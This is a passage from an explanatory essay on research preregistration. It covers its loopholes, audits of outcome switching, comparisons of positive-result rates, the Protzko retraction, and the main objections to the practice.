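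Disclosure lets readers see how much a choice mattered, which a plan alone does not. But the six rules do not cover transformations, cut-points or subgroups. They also do not solve the problem of forking paths, because a researcher could choose an analysis after looking at a plot, run only that one, and still obey every rule. Disclosure and a plan work best together, when the paper reports the planned result first and the alternatives beside it.

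### When the data or the instrument already exist

The date on a plan proves when someone filed it, but not what they knew at the time. If the data are already available, a researcher can run many analyses, then write and register a plan for the one with the most favourable result. Neumark's plan was convincing because the data on the wage increases did not exist yet. Casey and colleagues archived their detailed plan before analysing the follow-up data but after collecting most of them, and they advise others to archive theirs before collection begins.

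This is a serious limitation for observational research, which often uses old surveys or medical records. Vanderbilt Biostatistics' *Suggested Guidelines for Rigorous, Reproducible Research* suggests that plans may be even more important there than in randomised trials, because there is no single way to choose the analysis. Researchers can plan an analysis of the next wave of a survey, or ask whoever holds the data to withhold the outcomes until the plan is registered. Otherwise they can only state which data they have already seen, and readers have to trust them. Even someone who has never seen the data may know from published articles which variables tend to give significant results.

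The same problem arises when researchers use a language model to measure something, such as by classifying texts, because they can reword the instructions and rerun the model until they get the answer they want. In June 2026 Thomas and colleagues proposed registering the instructions, the settings and a rule for which future models are eligible, then using the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on questions with known answers, such as how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none). Across 20 models, settings that produced a false effect with one model failed to do so with the next in about 73% of cases. In their own preregistered test, six of seven such settings failed to reproduce the false effect. Requiring a new model therefore makes p-hacking considerably harder but does not prevent it. Vaccaro, who proposes a template for experiments on AI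 agents, also wants researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests.

### Freedom in the planning itself

Researchers also make choices while planning, and some of these favour a particular result before any data exist. *Minimising sample size across analysis strategies in preclinical research* (Ellenbach, Wilcke and colleagues, 2026) examines the choice of sample size. Animal researchers usually have to justify the number of animals before they get ethical approval. They may calculate the number needed for each suitable analysis and pick the analysis that needs the fewest.

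Ellenbach and colleagues give an invented example of a treatment whose outcome has five ordered categories. A collaborator estimates how patients will be distributed among the categories, and the researchers want 80% power.

| Analysis | People needed per group, by the collaborator's estimate | People actually needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 308 | 604 |
| Rank test (Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney) | 344 | 586 |
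| Proportional odds model | 340 | 578 |

The researchers would choose the t-test and recruit 308 people per group, which gives a power of only about 52%. Either of the other methods, with its larger sample, would have given about 57%. Most of the shortfall comes from the collaborator's optimism, but choosing the smallest sample size adds to it, because the analysis that seems to need the fewest people is often the one with the most optimistic estimate.

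Ellenbach and colleagues also ran simulations based on a cancer experiment in mice. Choosing the smallest sample reduced power substantially when effects were moderate and earlier information was uncertain. When effects were large, it reduced power less but also saved few animals. The researchers recommend choosing and justifying the analysis before calculating the sample size.

A company that hopes to find no harm from its product would benefit from a study with low statistical power, and it could run one while following its registered plan exactly. Readers of a preregistered null result should therefore check how small an effect the study could have detected.

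## Do preregistered studies give more trustworthy results?

Preregistration commits researchers to one analysis, so they cannot switch to a more favourable one. Preregistered studies should therefore have fewer significant results than others, and in most comparisons they do. But preregistered studies may also test riskier hypotheses, use larger samples or have more careful researchers, and any of these could change the results. The table shows the share of positive results, meaning those that supported the hypothesis or favoured the treatment.

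| Comparison | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Large American heart trials | 8% (2 of 25) | 57% (17 of 30) |
| Registered reports and ordinary psychology articles | 44% of 71 | 96% of 152 |
| Other preregistered psychology studies and similar studies | 69% (193 studies) | 68% (193 studies) |
| Parapsychology experiments | 16% | 46.6% |

### Why there are fewer positive results

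*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded between 1970 and 2012 by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Researchers had registered all 25 trials published from 2000 onwards before releasing the results, but none of the 30 published earlier.

Kaplan and Irvin found some other explanations for the decline unlikely. The newer treatments were not compared with stronger alternatives, since about six in ten trials used a placebo in both periods. Unpublished failures cannot explain much either, because researchers nearly always publish trials this expensive. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, some heart-related outcome other than the main one improved significantly. If researchers had been free to call such an outcome the main one, they would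 have reported a benefit in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials, about the same share as before 2000.

Still, Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. Ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less to add, and the agency had become more involved in designing the trials. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so researchers must have registered them after planning them, and perhaps after enrolling many patients. Researchers have little choice in how they count deaths, yet the number of trials in which the treatment significantly reduced deaths also fell, from 5 of the 19 with a usable result to 1 of 25. That drop could be due to chance, but it also fits the explanation that better care had made further improvement harder.

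The gap between ordinary articles and registered reports is largest in psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96% of ordinary articles reported support for their first hypothesis, a higher rate than in registered reports. Registered reports may have a lower rate partly because researchers use them to repeat doubtful findings, which would often fail under any analysis. But the choice of hypotheses cannot easily explain the 96%. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, studies with 80% power would support only 80% of them. Some failures must have disappeared, either as unpublished studies or as unreported analyses. The comparison cannot separate the two, because a registered report both restricts the analysis and guarantees publication.

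Another comparison, which excluded registered reports, matched each of 193 preregistered psychology studies with a study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. The share of positive results was practically the same in both groups, and effect sizes did not differ significantly (medians of 0.28 and 0.30, expressed as correlations). But the preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 people against 116), and their researchers were more likely to have calculated the sample size they needed (55% against 23%).

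This is the most discouraging result for ordinary preregistration, but the study's method may have hidden a benefit. For preregistered studies, the team counted the first result for each registered hypothesis. For the others, it counted nearly every result in the article, including minor ones that researchers had little reason to p-hack. All the studies, preregistered or not, were also published in journals that may have rejected null results.

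Parapsychology is a useful test case because, if nobody has psychic powers, all its hypotheses are equally false. If preregistered studies in the field produce fewer significant results, the reason cannot be that they tested less plausible hypotheses. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) compared studies from a parapsychology registry with unregistered studies published in journals over the same period. Significant results appeared in 16% of the registered studies, and the rate was about 30 percentage points higher among the unregistered ones. The difference therefore suggests selection of some kind, though part of it may be selection by journals. The 16% is still more than the 5% that chance would produce with one test per study.

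Repeating published studies also keeps the hypothesis the same. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson took 15 psychological effects for which there was both a meta-analysis of the literature and a large preregistered replication in many laboratories. The meta-analysis gave a significantly larger effect in 12 of the 15 cases, and on average the effect was about three times as large, according to Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*

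### Registration with and without a plan

Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised experiments, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. The main registry in economics, run by the American Economic Association, requires only basic information, and an analysis plan is optional. Of the 83 preregistered articles, 44 had a plan.

In their caliper tests of results near the .05 threshold, registration alone made no detectable difference. These results were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant in preregistered articles than in others (p = .45). Among preregistered articles, those with a plan had about 10 points fewer significant results near the threshold than those without one, and this difference was significant in four of five versions of the analysis. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much more likely a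 significant result was to reach publication than a non-significant one:

| Type of article | Relative chance of publication for a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| Preregistered without a plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with a plan | 1.38 |

This is reasonable evidence that registering with a plan is better than registering without one, but weak evidence that plans reduce p-hacking. In the caliper tests, articles with a plan did not differ significantly from unregistered articles. Perhaps the 39 economists or teams who registered without a plan were unusually inclined to p-hack, and wanted credit for registering without being restricted by a plan. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this self-selection could explain the pattern. They found no difference at the .10 threshold, and they had not preregistered the analysis of plans. True effects can also look like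 p-hacking in caliper tests.

Evidence from medicine is mixed too. Brodeur and colleagues cite two studies. Oostrom found that registration requirements made drug trials less likely to favour the sponsor's product. Fang and Humphreys, in an unpublished study, found that similar requirements at medical journals did not change the distribution of p-values near the thresholds.

### How often researchers depart from their plans

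One reason for these modest effects is that many researchers do not follow their registered plans. In 2015 Ben Goldacre and colleagues started COMPare, a project that checked every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks against its protocol or registry entry. On average, the 67 trials correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes each without disclosing that these were new. Replacing planned outcomes with others is called outcome switching. Goldacre's team sent the journals letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

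Audits in psychology have found similar problems. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz, 2026) cites an audit in which only one of 27 preregistered studies disclosed all its departures from the plan, and another in which about half of the preregistered studies left out at least one registered hypothesis. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues found that about a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes not mentioned in the registration. Eight of the 83 articles reported no estimate at all for a registered outcome.

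These figures do not show how many researchers were hiding something. Maziarz describes a study in which observers followed Dutch medical researchers through a registered trial. The researchers made some decisions without realising there was an alternative, so they could not have registered them. Other researchers may have forgotten what they wrote years earlier.

Reviewers seldom notice when an article departs from its preregistered plan, because comparing the two is slow. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. The paper describes a tool, also called RegCheck, that finds the relevant passages in both documents and uses a language model to check whether they agree. The tool also displays the original passages so that a person can check each judgement.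 This precaution is sensible because, according to evidence the paper cites, adding or removing a colon in the required answer format can change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating how well the tool works.

### Loopholes

Röseler (2025), in *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking*, shows that a plan written only in words does not fully prevent p-hacking, even for an analysis as simple as a correlation. For example, "We will correlate age with reaction time" leaves researchers free to choose the type of correlation and how to handle missing answers.

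A long preregistration can still omit important information. The research blog Data Colada criticised a study that compared two preregistration templates. Most of the plans for one template came from a source that had selected them for being informative, the quality the study measured. The study's own preregistration was 6,247 words long but did not mention this selection.

Researchers can search for a favourable result in advance by registering several plans privately and publishing only a successful one. Readers can discover this only if the other plans become public. Researchers can also drop whole studies. The blog post *The paper is the preregistration of the replication* objects to leaving out a preregistered study for lacking the predicted effects, because researchers can nearly always find a good reason to leave a study out once they have seen the data.

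Late registration is harder to detect. Brodeur and colleagues counted an experiment as preregistered if its researchers had registered it before it ended. Only 29 of the 83 articles would have qualified if registration had to come before the experiment began. They were stricter about their own study, which they asked readers to treat as exploratory. They had filed their plan after collecting the test statistics but before analysing them, and could not prove that the analysis came later.

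Some researchers use the word "preregistered" for results from analyses that were not in the plan. *It's Ariely time* (2024) describes a psychology article about pledges whose abstract called the study "pre-registered", although its statistical evidence did not come from the registered analyses. Readers could see this discrepancy because the plan was public. Without the plan, they could only have suspected that the researchers chose the analyses afterwards.

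The same kind of check led to the retraction of a prominent paper about good research practice. In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues, including Nelson from the Beatles experiment, published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and then tried to replicate them. The researchers used large samples, preregistration and open methods, and reported that 86% of the replications succeeded. They also said they had preregistered all the analyses. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer pointed out that the analyses behind the main claim had not been preregistered, and that the researchers had originally set out to study whether effects shrink as studies are repeated.

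The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. It said that the statement about preregistration was false and that Protzko and colleagues had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. They accepted that the statement was wrong but disputed the other criticisms. The retraction does not mean that the 16 effects were false. But the study had no comparison group of laboratories working in the ordinary way, so even a correctly registered version could not have shown that preregistration caused the high success rate.

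### When leaving the plan improves a test

Following a bad plan can produce a worse test than departing from it. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that departing from a plan is justified when it makes the conclusion more valid, for example because the plan contained a mistake or the data violated one of its assumptions.

*"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2025) describes one such case, an experiment on sleep among poor city dwellers. The researchers had planned to measure daily net savings, meaning deposits minus withdrawals. But participants withdrew large sums just before the study ended, which made net savings a poor measure of how much they had tried to save. The researchers therefore preferred to use deposits and interest, and disclosed the change. A reader could still ask whether they would have changed the measure if net savings had given the result they hoped for.

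Sarfati and Vilfort show when the answer affects the statistics. If the reason has nothing to do with the data, such as an oversight in the plan or a new statistical method, the usual p-value remains valid. If researchers report an unplanned result only because it is significant, readers see it only in samples where it passed the threshold. The p-value then has to allow for this. In the simplest case, with a two-tailed test at .05,

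corrected p = Pr(a result at least this extreme, if there is no effect) / 0.05

For z = 2.1, the usual p-value is .0357 and the corrected one is .0357/.05 = .71. For z = 4, the corrected p-value is still only about .001. So an unplanned finding that was reported because it was significant is almost worthless as evidence if it barely reached significance, but a very strong one remains significant after the correction.

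The correction relies on researchers saying honestly under what conditions they would have reported the result. Sarfati and Vilfort suggest that journals could agree on a default rule, such as assuming that researchers report unplanned findings only if they are significant at .05. Experimental economists would probably welcome some guidance. In a 2023 survey, 74% of them wanted clearer norms, and although 83% accepted disclosed departures from a plan, they disagreed about how large these could be.

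### Objections to preregistration

The political scientist Rose McDermott, in *Breaking free*, argues that preregistration restricts creativity and is mostly virtue signalling, because readers take it as a sign of quality instead of judging the research. The usual reply, summed up in the title of a 2024 blog post about the article, *Preregistration is a floor, not a ceiling*, is that a plan sets the minimum researchers must report, and they can add other findings if they label them as unplanned. Plans do not seem to have restricted researchers in practice. Preregistered economics articles contained 59 test statistics on average, compared with 48 in other articles, and the preregistered psychology studies in the matched comparison received slightly more citations. But McDermott is right about readers who trust a registration number without reading the plan, since registration alone did not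 predict more trustworthy results in economics.

A more serious objection is that preregistration can take too much work. The economist Benjamin Olken has pointed out how hard it is to plan for every possible result. If later analyses depend on ten earlier findings, each of which could be significant or not, a complete plan would have to cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. The sleep researchers wrote a 31-page plan and still left one analysis open, because it depended on whether part of the experiment worked as intended. This work is hardest for researchers without assistants or much time. Sticking strictly to a plan can also waste expensive data if researchers don't examine an unexpected pattern.

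Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues propose a compromise in which researchers publish a short report of all the planned results and can then write a paper that departs from the plan. Readers could compare the two. Some of the work that preregistration requires is also useful to the researcher. In *Why I like preregistration (and it's not about p-hacking)* (2025), Gelman values preregistration because it makes him simulate data as if the effect exists and try out the analysis before the study. This can reveal that a study is too small or measures the wrong thing while there is still time to change it.

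Aba Szollosi and colleagues object that preregistration does not improve a poor theory. If a theory does not imply a particular prediction, registering one does not make the test more informative about the theory. This is true, and registering a test would not have fixed this weakness in the theory about fertile women and red clothes. But people often need to know whether an effect exists before they can explain it. A registered trial can show that a drug saves lives even if the theory that led to the drug is wrong.

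Other critics consider preregistration unnecessary if researchers show all their analyses. Rubin argues that readers can judge a result without knowing when the researchers chose the analysis, if the researchers demonstrate their integrity in other ways. Devezer and colleagues add that a test chosen after seeing the data can be valid if the calculation takes the choice into account, as Sarfati and Vilfort's correction does. Both arguments are sound in principle, but readers usually have only the researcher's word that the list of analyses is complete, or that the rule for choosing one was as described. A dated plan gives them something to check and identifies one analysis as the main test. Naming a main test matters when, as in the late-night experiment, only two of eight defensible specifications are significant.

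Maziarz objects that even with perfect plans, researchers may register whatever design seems likely to contradict the existing literature. They have a reason to do so because journals prefer new and surprising results, and they have the opportunity because results often depend on small details of design and analysis. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". It could produce excellent preregistered studies that disagree with each other. Each study would still have a false-positive rate of 5%, which is an improvement over a hidden search. But if twenty teams each register a different test of an effect that does not exist, on average one will get a false positive, and a journal that prefers surprising results may publish that one. Registered reports reduce this risk because the journal decides whether to publish a study before its results are known.
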